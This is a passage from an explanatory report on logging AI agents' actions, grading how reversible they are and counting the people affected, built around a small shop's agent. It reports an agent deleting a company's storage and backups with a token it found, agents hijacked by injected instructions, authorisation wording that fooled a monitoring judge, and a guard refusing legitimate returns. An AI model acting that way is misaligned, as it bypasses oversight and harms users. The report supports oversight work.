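The operator can read the main quantities from this entry, but several facts are missing. The email service accepted the messages, but some may not have arrived. The entry also lacks the number of redeemed codes, and the shop will never add it if logging stops when the agent finishes its session. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that significant effects may appear after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to outlast it by a long time. The shop could schedule a second entry for the day the code expires, with the same action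 number and the redemption count from the checkout system.

Even the $3,000 ceiling depends on whether the checkout system restricts who can use the code, which the entry doesn't show. If the system accepts the code from anyone and a customer posts it on a coupon site, the cost could be much higher. The log should therefore record the restriction the checkout system enforces, which may differ from the one in the agent's email.

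### What current logging formats provide

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for AI systems. The basic unit is a *span*, the record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for an agent's name, version and identifier, and for the conversation an operation belongs to. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, also lists the tool's name and the call's identifier, parameters and result in its documentation.

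These fields cover a good part of the sample entry, but some may be empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes message content opt-in, including the arguments and results of tool calls, and warns that this content is likely to contain personal data. An operator who keeps the default settings may therefore have a log that shows how many tokens the model used but not the arguments it sent to the tool.

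The agent fields also omit who authorised the agent to act and under what constraints. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* observes that an auditor wants this information, whereas the fields show a developer which version of the software ran. The shop would have to add the employee's name and any approval itself.

The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions remained in development in May 2026 and that every release from 1.37 to 1.41 had changed the parts that cover generative AI. One of these releases renamed the field for the model's provider. An operator who wants to compare this year's footprints with last year's should record which version of the format each log uses.

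### Calls and consequences

A log of calls records what the agent asked a system to do, but the system may do more than that. The PocketOS agent's command named a single storage volume, but the backups were lost with it. Comparing the company's storage before and after the command would have shown both losses.

Because the comparison uses the starting state as its baseline, it also includes other people's changes. The shop can reduce this problem by taking the two snapshots close together and matching each change to a call. But no comparison of states will reveal action 1, which only reads records.

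Setia and colleagues tested how much each kind of evidence contributes to detecting harm. They gave language-model judges the same list of harms and the same reasoning-effort setting, and varied only the evidence. One judge read the *trajectory* (the task, every tool call and the agent's final message). Another could inspect the environment with read-only tools but never saw the trajectory. A combined judge had both the trajectory and the tools.

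The researchers took their test cases from existing benchmarks. Two environments from DecodingTrust contained attacks such as stealing files, logging keystrokes and copying payment-card details, and an independent check confirmed which attacks had succeeded. A third set, OS-Harm, contained 150 episodes of agents using a computer, and people had labelled each episode as harmful or harmless. The table shows the harms each approach detected, counting only harms on which both single-source judges reached a verdict.

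| Environment | Harms | Trajectory judge | Environment judge | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 41 (93%) |
| Browser | 22 | 5 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 21 (95%) |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) |

Across the two DecodingTrust environments, the judge that saw only the trajectory detected 53% of harms. Flagging an episode when either judge reported harm raised detection to 94%. Nearly all of the gain came from the judge that inspected the environment, which found 60 of the 66 harms by itself. The browser result is so lopsided partly because it is harder to tell what a click did from the record of it than to tell what a typed command did from its text.

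On OS-Harm the trajectory judge did slightly better. Ten harms across the three sets were visible only to the trajectory judge, and in eight of these the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but changed nothing in its environment. The OS-Harm labels also came from people who had read the trajectories, which probably favoured the judge that read them too.

Two of the environment judge's failures are relevant to measuring a footprint. In one, the judge checked before a keylogger's effect had appeared. In the other, the agent had deleted a file, and the judge couldn't tell whether the file had ever existed. The trajectory contained the delete command, and the researchers' own check had a snapshot from before the attack, but the judge had neither. The shop would have the same problem with action 6 if its log held no count of customer records from before the deletion.

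Better detection came with more false alarms. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes, the trajectory judge alone wrongly flagged 6, and the two judges together flagged 15. Some of the extra alarms could be real harms that the people labelling trajectories could not see, but Setia and colleagues count them all as errors and expect a better-designed judge to raise fewer. The environment judge also abstained on 26 of 75 browser episodes.

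Giving all the evidence to one judge worked less well than combining the verdicts of two separate judges. On OS-Harm, the single judge detected 69% of harms, compared with 77% for the pair. The differences in the other environments came down to one or two episodes. The single judge, which already had an account of what happened, also investigated less. It made an average of 12.6 tool calls per episode, compared with 24.1 for the judge that had only the environment.

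That account can also mislead, because the agent and whoever instructs it write part of it. Setia and colleagues varied the wording of a task while keeping the agent's command and its effect the same. When the task asked for a confirmation of compliance, the trajectory judge detected the harm in four of six runs. When a long statement that the work was authorised accompanied the same request, it detected the harm in one of six. The environment judge detected the harm in all six runs with both wordings. Six runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, or even to rule out chance. Still, an operator has good reason to store the agent's explanations separately from the facts about each call, and to check an approval against the approver's own record.

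Inspecting every action this way would be expensive. A run of the environment judge cost about $0.04 with a cheap model and $0.51 with GPT-4.1. Setia and colleagues recommend using the judge occasionally to discover kinds of harm that existing checks miss, then writing simple automatic checks for those. For instance, the shop could count its customer records before and after every call that can write to the database, at almost no cost.

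### When the earlier steps decide

Some actions look harmless even when you can see their full arguments, because the information that makes them harmful appeared earlier in the agent's work. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark devoted to this problem, using office tasks such as sending notifications and publishing product updates.

The researchers began each test case with a workflow that complied with company policy. They stopped just before the final action, identified the facts that made it compliant, and changed an earlier step so that one of those facts no longer held. Each harmful case therefore has a harmless counterpart that ends in the same action. A case qualified only if neither the final action nor any single earlier step revealed the violation. The cases fall into four equal groups.

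| What makes the action harmful | Example |
|---|---|
| Accumulated information | A form for a marketing partner combines customers' identities with their purchase histories |
| The destination | An order notification goes to someone other than the verified customer |
| Missing authorisation | A promotional update goes live without the approval it requires |
| A shifted goal | An agent asked to change a shop's banner also changes another setting |

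An evaluator that saw only the final action, with its arguments and visible content, detected 9 of the 100 violations. An evaluator that first reconstructed the relevant state from the earlier steps and the company's records detected 96, and it allowed 94% of the harmless counterparts. In a separate set of 40 e-commerce cases, the detection rates were 8% and 93%. Cong and colleagues repeated the main test with four other models as evaluators and found gaps of similar size.

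The gap is this large partly because of the study's design, as the researchers acknowledge. They excluded cases in which the final action revealed the violation, so an evaluator that saw only that action was bound to do badly. In a control set of 24 cases where the final action did reveal the violation, both evaluators caught all of them. The figures show how much reconstruction helps when the evidence lies in earlier steps, but they provide little information about how often that happens in ordinary work.

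A rule-based safeguard that could read the earlier steps, but did not work out the state they had produced, left 92% of these violations in place. The successful evaluator also received approval records, details of destinations and labels for sensitive data. An operator whose log lacks these cannot expect to reproduce the result, however good the model that reads it.

Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at an unnamed e-commerce company. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of outcomes violated policy. But by the researchers' measure of residual risk, 61% of risky workflows ended in a proposed action that would break policy, including some whose effects had not yet occurred. They counted a violation only if they could reproduce it by replaying the action in an isolated copy of the system. In their example, which is close to action 4, the agent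 sends a draft campaign to an outside marketing platform. This is routine unless the company's cost prices or profit margins have ended up in the draft.

Someone who didn't recognise the figures as confidential would not spot such a leak from the sample entry for action 4, so the shop should add to the entry a list of the files the agent read while drafting the email, with their sensitivity labels. The audit took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost an estimated $0.0028 per action, or $2.80 for a day of 1,000 calls. Cong and colleagues suggest auditing actions with external effects before they happen and checking internal ones later or by sampling.

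### Connecting records that different parties hold

No single party necessarily has the whole record. The shop knows who gave the instruction, the email company knows which messages arrived, and the model provider may see individual calls without being able to connect them, as in Anthropic's study of tool calls. Chan and colleagues note that tool providers generally see only what concerns their own service. The supplier in action 5 would see a cancellation but wouldn't know what instruction led to it or whether an agent sent it.

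Chan and colleagues examined *agent identifiers* as a way to connect these records. An identifier indicates that an agent is involved in an interaction and may specify which one. In a request to another company's system, it could be a line in the header, like those web browsers already send. It could also link to an *agent card*, which might describe the agent's underlying model, its permissions and goals, and the people and companies responsible for it. A supplier that received a suspicious cancellation could then contact the right operator, and the operator could find the matching entry in its own log.

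Real-time monitoring can stop a problematic action without storing anything, while *activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. An operator could keep high-level summaries for low-risk work and complete records for high-risk work. A summary is adequate for measuring a footprint only if it includes the quantities. For example, "sent a promotional mailing" is too brief, but "sent 300 messages offering up to $3,000 in discounts" may be enough.

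Identifiers work less well when an agent creates sub-agents. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, and that an operator who wanted to stop an agent might also have to find and stop its sub-agents. If the operator's own software starts the sub-agents, it can give each one its parent's identifier. But an agent that can run code might start another program without using that software, and then nothing would link that program's actions to the original task.

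An agent may also reach systems that nobody connected to the log. If the shop's agent found a password for the email service, as the PocketOS agent found its token, and used it to send email directly, a log attached to the official email tool would not record those messages. The shop could detect this by comparing the email company's list of sent messages with its own log each day and investigating any message without a matching entry. This works only for services the shop knows about, so for the rest it has to restrict which outside systems the agent can reach.

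Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options that needed more research and did not test them. People who run agents on their own computers could leave out identifiers and logs, so a missing identifier is weak evidence that a person rather than an agent sent a message.

### Legal duties and the privacy of logs

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation using the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match. It does not mention tool arguments, recipients or prior states, so a provider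 has to work out which of these its system needs to log.

The shop's agent would probably fall outside this duty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* places customer-service and marketing agents mainly under transparency rules and data-protection law, although a customer-service agent can become high-risk if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions. The paper still advises every provider to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An operator that logs footprints will already have much of this inventory.

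The duty does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed the original dates partly because the technical standards were late. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis for logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, which would leave providers about six months to adapt.

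Lawyers and engineers can reasonably disagree about how much Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from how people oversee the system. This is one interpretation of rules that nobody has had to follow yet. Still, it is persuasive as practical advice, because a log that records an approval but not what the approver saw cannot show whether the approval was a real check.

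Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Providers have a matching duty under Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Both articles refer specifically to data-protection law, which may require a shorter period. The model provider may not have a spare copy, since Chan and colleagues report that some providers let business customers switch off logging of inputs and outputs.

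More detailed logs create greater privacy risks. The full entry for action 4 contains 300 people's addresses and shows that they had stopped buying from the shop. Chan and colleagues warn that, over a longer period, information about agents could amount to information about the people who use them, which governments or companies could exploit for surveillance. They recommend giving each reader only the records and detail their purpose requires.

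The shop can follow this advice and still keep its footprint measurements, because most of the calculation uses only counts and amounts. It could keep the number 300, the $3,000 ceiling and the eventual redemption count for years. It should store the addresses separately, where few employees can open them. It may need them to send a correction, but it can delete them once the code has expired and the time for complaints has passed.

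## Grading how far an action can be undone

Once the log shows what an agent changed, the operator can ask how much of it can be restored. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have saved the full earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. The actor must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

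One of these conditions can easily hold without the others. A log might contain every word of a deleted record, but an agent without permission to write to the database can't use it to restore the record. A perfect copy of a mailing list doesn't let the agent take back a wrong email that the people on the list have already received.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi build five reversibility classes on these conditions.

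| Class | Name | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | All three conditions hold |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state, at a bounded cost that the operator can know in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things also belong here |
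| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate |

The class describes what a call does if it succeeds as requested, so a tool malfunction doesn't change the class. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The software that Waghmare and Sufi wrote to apply the classes puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4. A rule can move a call to a lower class only if the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, does not automatically count as R0, because it can call functions that do more than read.

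Operators can lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first, except when the action is a disclosure. The software then requires confirmation that the copy exists before the call goes ahead, and restores the original class if the copying fails.

### The six actions, graded

| No. | Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 40 order records | R0 | Nothing changes |
| 2 | Edits a shipping note | R1 | The system saved the old version and the agent can write it back |
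| 3 | Refunds $120 | R2 | The shop's terms let it charge a mistaken refund back |
| 4 | Emails 300 customers a discount code | R4 | 300 people have received the offer |
| 5 | Cancels an $8,000 supplier order | R2 | The supplier will reinstate it for $400 |
| 6 | Deletes 2,000 customer records | R3 | Staff can rebuild them by hand from payment records and old emails |

Several of these grades depend on facts that the list of actions leaves out. The shipping note is R1 only until someone outside the shop, such as the courier, reads the new version. The refund is R2 only if the shop can take the money back by itself at a known cost. If it has to ask the customer to return the $120, the refund is R3 because recovery depends on another person. Other schemes are stricter about payments. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for undoing an agent's work across applications, counts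 a completed financial settlement as irreversible. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, tags payments as unrecoverable.

The deletion is the hardest to grade. "No backup" suggests unrecoverable destruction, which is R4 by definition. R3 is correct only if everything that matters in the records also exists elsewhere, as much of PocketOS's lost data did in payment histories and confirmation emails. If the records include notes from years of phone calls that nobody kept anywhere else, the grade should be R4.

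The supplier learns about the cancellation and the customers learn about the discount, but the two actions are two classes apart because of the convention Waghmare and Sufi use for messages. A message is R4 if its purpose is to deliver content to outsiders. If a notice only accompanies a change, such as a cancellation, the call takes the class of that change. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and other researchers draw it elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classes a sent email with deletions because the recipients have read it.

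The stricter grade makes more sense for the discount email. The shop could limit the cost by switching the code off and apologising, but doing so would break a promise to 300 people.

An R4 action can be less serious than one in a lower class. Most shop owners would rather send a mistaken discount email than lose 2,000 customer records, even though the email has the higher class. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity.

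### Evidence for the grades

Waghmare and Sufi published the classes with a registry of grades for 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. In the registry, 333 tools are in R0, 115 are in R4, and 88 are in the three classes in between. The grades are drafts that the researchers prepared with help from AI.

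Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and left two unrated because there was too little evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

The 51% figure does not measure accuracy, because the reviewer was a co-author who mostly approved AI-suggested ratings in batches, so neither set of grades is an independent standard for the other. The sample also overrepresents the tools people find hardest to grade, those rated R1 and R2. It includes every such tool in the registry, so they make up a third of the sample but only 9% of the registry.

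The review's agreement with the registry varied by class. It agreed with 28 of 34 R0 grades and 30 of 34 R4 grades, but with only one of the 31 R1 (restorable) grades. It moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. The disagreements involved questions such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. An operator should therefore be most suspicious of a claim that an action is fully restorable, which is also the claim most likely to let an action through unchecked.

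Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where their software would have asked for approval. The runs came from two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in an agent's data can hijack the agent, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The software asks for approval of any call rated R2 or higher. Its session guard raises a call to R4 if the agent has already read data in that session and the call could send data to a destination the operator hasn't approved. They compared the software with a simple rule that asks before every write and never before a read.

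| | Session guard | Read/write rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable attack actions flagged, of 29 | 29 | 18 |
| Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,904 | 1,895 |

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, but the researchers could link it to a particular action in only 29 of them and left out the rest, so the guard's result of 29 out of 29 is not a detection rate of 100%. The 11 attacks that the guard caught and the simple rule missed all depend on treating a web page fetch as a way for data to leak out, because the address an agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reads, the guard flagged 18, the same as the simple rule.

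The approval counts have a similar limitation. A replay keeps counting requests after the first one, even though a refusal in a real run might have changed everything the agent did next. The guard also did not reduce the burden of approval, although the researchers had hoped it might. It would have asked for approval before about 22% of the calls in harmless runs, far above the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic judged irreversible. This is partly because it also asks about compensable actions.

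### Hints that come with the tools

Grading hundreds of tools by hand is slow, so operators may prefer to use the tool makers' descriptions. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. If a server omits the hints, the defaults are the worst case for all four.

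The hints are only advisory. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete your files, so software should distrust a server's hints unless it has reason to trust the server. The post recommends using the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, and relying on controls the server cannot override for guarantees. The protocol's July revision lists no changes to the hints.

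Even accurate hints omit some of the information needed to classify a tool. Waghmare and Sufi converted hints into classes and compared the results with their registry. They assigned R0 to read-only tools and R4 to any other tool that reaches outside parties. Among tools confined to a closed system, they assigned R3 to destructive ones and R1 to the rest. For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the hint-based class differed from the registry class. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. No combination of hints produces R2, the class for compensable tools, so all 13 of those tools were certain to differ.

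The registry's grades are drafts, so this is not an error rate for the hints either. Switching from the registry to the hints would change the approval requirement for 61 tools. The software would start asking for approval for 41 of them and stop asking for the other 20. Ten tools graded R4 in the registry have a read-only hint.

A larger survey suggests that most hints give little information about destructive actions. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. They found at least one hint on 74% of the tools, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had filled in all four hints on each. Without that publisher, the share fell to 53%. The "destructive" hint is meaningful only for tools that can write. Only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful value for it, and 3.1% were marked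 destructive.

None of the four hints covers how to undo a call, what the undo costs or how long it remains possible. The hints for the supplier's cancellation tool could mark it as destructive and as reaching an outside party. The action is R2 because the supplier will reinstate the order for 5%, but the hints cannot record that.

An agent may not see the hints. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the description a model receives often contains only a tool's name, purpose and parameters. They trained small models to ask before making destructive calls, but the models did so much less often with unfamiliar tools. Adding the hints to the tool descriptions helped only a little. These results favour putting the check in the software around the model.

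### Searching for a way back

A class applies to one call, but an agent often proposes several changes at once. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that looks for a complete undo sequence before it allows the changes. For each tool that changes something, an expert first records which of five relations applies.

| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | A pair of tools that set and restore the same field | w |
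| It can undo itself under a stated condition | Changing the baggage on the same reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for it, at a loss | Rebooking a flight and paying the price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | Sending a certificate by email | 0 |

Here w is the expert's confidence in the relation, at most 1, and "loss" is a weight from 0 to just under 1 for what compensation doesn't recover, such as a cancellation fee. POLAR then follows four steps.

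1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls the agent has made so far.
2. It goes through the proposed changes, starting with the most recent, and looks for a relation that would undo each one in the current state.
3. It scores each undo step and takes the lowest score as the score of the whole sequence.
4. It refuses the changes if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

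Suppose the shop's agent proposes to edit the shipping note and cancel the supplier order. Restoring the saved version exactly reverses the edit, so with full confidence that step scores 1. For the cancellation, an expert might set w at 0.95 and use the 5% fee as the loss, giving 0.95 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.90. The sequence takes the lowest step score, 0.90, so POLAR allows both steps. If the agent adds the discount email, which scores 0, the whole sequence scores 0 and POLAR refuses it.

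Taking the lowest score prevents several easy steps from hiding an impossible one, but it ignores the total amount that could be lost. If the expert measures the loss as a percentage fee, cancelling an $80 order scores the same as cancelling an $8,000 order, and ten cancellations score the same as one. The sequence is only a hypothesis, since POLAR neither carries it out nor simulates the state after the change.

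The score is also coarser than its decimals make it look. Among 979 sequences that POLAR approved, it took only four values: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. In practice, it sorts these sequences into four classes, and weights chosen by an expert determine which classes clear the threshold.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three domains (airline, retail and telecom), attempting 150 runs with each version of every combination. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, and the two that had done best without a guard scored lower. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 0.351 to 0.462. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

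The reward measures whether the agent completed its task as the benchmark requires, so a higher reward does not show that POLAR prevented harm. Stopping a damaging action might not change the reward. Nobody labelled the 1,745 decisions POLAR blocked as harmful or harmless. In retail, it most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have asked for, and refusing a legitimate return lowers the reward without making anyone safer.

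The airline gains may not come from the search. When the researchers switched off every relation except exact inverses, which the airline rules don't contain, POLAR refused nearly every change. Reward for Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may do better if it can't make any. Kang and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether POLAR is better than a trivial guard that blocks every change. For now, its main advantage is that each refusal comes with a reason an operator can inspect, such as "no tool reverses this booking change".

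### Ratios and learned estimates

Zhai and colleagues summarise an agent's whole toolset in one number. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. "Idempotent" usually means safe to repeat, but they use it for actions that change nothing. The *reversibility ratio* of a task T is

ρ(T) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

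If each of the shop's six actions has its own tool, only reading orders and editing notes count in the numerator, so ρ is 2/6, or 0.33.

The ratio is available before the agent starts, so it is useful for comparing designs. It also directs attention to the tools. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner cannot unsend an email, and that the only way to avoid the problem is to change what the tools do or when the agent uses them. Railway made such a change when it added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface.

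But the ratio counts available tools and ignores how often the agent uses them. A day with 990 order lookups and 10 mass emails has the same ratio as a day with those numbers reversed. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n with unavoidable costs. For the shop, that would be about 667 of its 1,000 daily calls. The inference works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, and an agent that mostly reads doesn't do that. The shop could measure the footprint better by counting the calls in each class.

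In their experiments, users changed their minds partway through a task, and a language model scored the quality of the results on a five-point scale. As the ratio fell from 1.0 to 0.25, the score for their recovery method fell from 3.70 to 2.92. The score for an agent that knew the revised request from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so the need to undo earlier work explains only part of the drop.

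Another approach is to learn reversibility from experience, without an expert's list. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, across all possible ways of acting afterwards, that the agent ever returns to the state it just left. This is similar to the reachability measure used in relative reachability, but it covers only one state.

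To estimate how likely an agent is to return to an earlier state under its usual behaviour, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to look at two moments from the same run and predict which came first. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, so the network predicts the order with high confidence, which suggests that the change is irreversible. A box that an agent pushes back and forth appears on the left before the right about as often as the reverse, so the order is hard to predict. The researchers proved that their estimate is at least half the true probability of return, so an estimate of 0.05 means that the true probability is at most 0.10.

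The method assumes that the agent's behaviour varies enough to show what is possible, but office work often breaks this assumption. If staff always change a note from "packing" to "sent" and never back, the network would learn that the edit is irreversible, although anyone could easily reverse it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines a reversibility estimate with a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move. This reduced falls by over 99.8% in a small gridworld with a cliff. However, the simulator supplies the rollback, and a shop has no equivalent for an email it has already sent.

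### Restoring the past at a colleague's expense

The reversibility classes treat restoration as a return to the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else makes changes before an agent's action is undone. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The result was the same for all four versions of the file they used.

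| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the two histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

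In a test with SQLite, a small database system, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so comparing the two would have shown a perfect recovery even though the added row was lost.

Undoing changes in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, failed in a more confusing way. The standard way to undo a *commit*, or saved set of changes, is to step the project back by one commit. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, this removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. The undo also failed to restore everything when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work. The registry's R1 grade for this Git tool therefore needs a condition.

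Preparation can also make an action easier to undo than its class suggests. The registry grades SQLite's general write tool R4, because the change is final by the time the tool returns. When the researchers saved the old values first, they could reverse the agent's update without losing a later change to a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, the undo did nothing, because the row no longer held the agent's value.

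Waghmare and Sufi chose small local cases that were likely to expose problems, and no later edits arrived while an undo was running. The tests therefore show how recovery fails, but not how often it would fail in an office.

The same thing could easily happen to the shop's shipping note. Suppose the agent changes the delivery date at 10:00 and a colleague adds "leave with neighbour" at 10:30. If the agent restores the saved version at 11:00, it deletes the colleague's instruction, and the parcel may go back to the depot. Before restoring anything, the system should check that the note hasn't changed since the agent edited it, and ask a person if it has.

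*CoAgent* makes this kind of preparation part of every tool. Each tool has one step that saves what an undo would need, another that makes the change, and a third that reverses it. For instance, a tool that deletes a database first copies the database's structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. The copies last only until the agent's session makes its work final, so the shop would have to keep them longer to correct mistakes that people notice the next day.

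### Consequences that outlast the undo

Even a perfect undo reverses only what the agent did, not what other people may already have done in response. Trofimov and Novikov call this *phantom compensation*. In their example, an agent sends an offer, a supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but it doesn't reverse what the supplier did, because software cannot compensate for a reaction it doesn't control and may never detect.

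The supplier order in action 5 can have the same problem. Paying $400 reinstates the order, but by then the supplier may have sold the goods to another shop or given away the production slot. If the reinstated order arrives two weeks late and the shop runs out of stock, the cancellation costs more than $400. R2 is still a fair grade if the supplier guarantees the original delivery date, but without that guarantee, the fee doesn't account for losses from late delivery.

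Trying to undo an action can also cause harm. Suppose the agent sends the cancellation, but the connection fails before the supplier's system replies, so the agent cannot tell whether the order still exists. If it assumes the cancellation went through and places the order again, the shop may owe $16,000 for two deliveries. Trofimov and Novikov call a correction made without knowing the outcome an *orphaned compensation*. To avoid one, the agent needs a way to check the order's status in the supplier's system before it tries to correct anything.

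A later correction can't reliably undo other people's reactions, so the remaining option is to delay when outsiders can see the change. The shop could hold the 300 emails in its own outbox for ten minutes. During that time, it could cancel the mailing without any customer knowing, and the action would meet the conditions for R1. When the hold ends, the action becomes R4.

*Task-State Governance* describes an undo screen that previews which steps the system would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for. The shop's log could show the same information, and the entry for a reinstated supplier order could include a space for any delay the supplier reports later.

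## Counting people affected, resources moved and unrequested effects

One email to a customer and a mailing to 300 fall in the same reversibility class, because nobody can recall either. To tell them apart, the operator has to count the people an action affects and the resources it moves. The operator also needs to know which effects somebody requested, since a mailing that a manager ordered and an identical one sent by mistake produce the same counts.

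Researchers have mostly studied harm to the user. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, points out that agent-safety tests generally leave out people who never interact with the agent but are affected by what it does. An operator who wants to count these people has to work out a method.

### Counting third parties

The count can proceed in five steps.

1. List the direct recipients of anything the agent sent. Count people rather than messages, and replace each group address with the members it had at the time.
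2. Add the people whose records, money or rights changed, such as a customer who lost access to an account.
3. Add the people who depend on whatever the agent changed, such as customers who needed the checkout while it was down.
4. Remove duplicates, the operator and the user. Count companies separately from people, because a supplier may have one employee or thousands.
5. Keep the three subtotals as well as the total.

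In the PocketOS case, the first step counts no recipients because the agent sent nobody a message. The second step adds the rental firms, which lost their bookings, and the third adds the drivers at the firms' counters.

The log should supply the first two subtotals, but the third usually has to be estimated from normal usage. If 40 customers an hour normally use the shop's checkout and the agent breaks it for three hours, the outage affects about 120 people, even if the agent made only one tool call.

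### Where to stop the chain

Effects have further effects. If the shop's agent cancels the supplier order, the supplier may cancel a lorry, and the driver may lose a day's pay.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, had to draw this line for a system that repairs cloud software. Such software consists of many small services that call one another, so restarting one can slow down several others. Before allowing a repair, the system simulates it and calculates a score:

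B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three links of the one that action a would change. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. p(s | a) is the share of the simulated period in which the service is disrupted, meaning that its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. If a restart would disrupt a login service with a weight of 0.8 for a quarter of the period and a photo service with a weight of 0.3 for all of it, the score is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5.

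Cai and colleagues stopped at three links because effects further out had contributed less than 2% of the total disruption in a pilot study. That cutoff comes from one test application, but an operator could set its own cutoff the same way, by following the chain in a few past incidents and stopping where further links added a negligible amount. The method also assumes a complete map of which services depend on which. The researchers concede that such a map may be incomplete for fast-changing software, and no shop has one for its customers and suppliers.

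Without that kind of data, the shop could stop counting wherever the next effect depends on someone else's decision. If its agent breaks the order-tracking page, customers can't follow their parcels whatever anyone decides, so the shop counts them. The supplier can choose whether to cancel the lorry, so the count for action 5 stops at the supplier. Two people applying this rule should get similar counts. But the rule leaves out reactions that anyone could have foreseen, so the shop should note those next to the number.

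### People the agent only reads about

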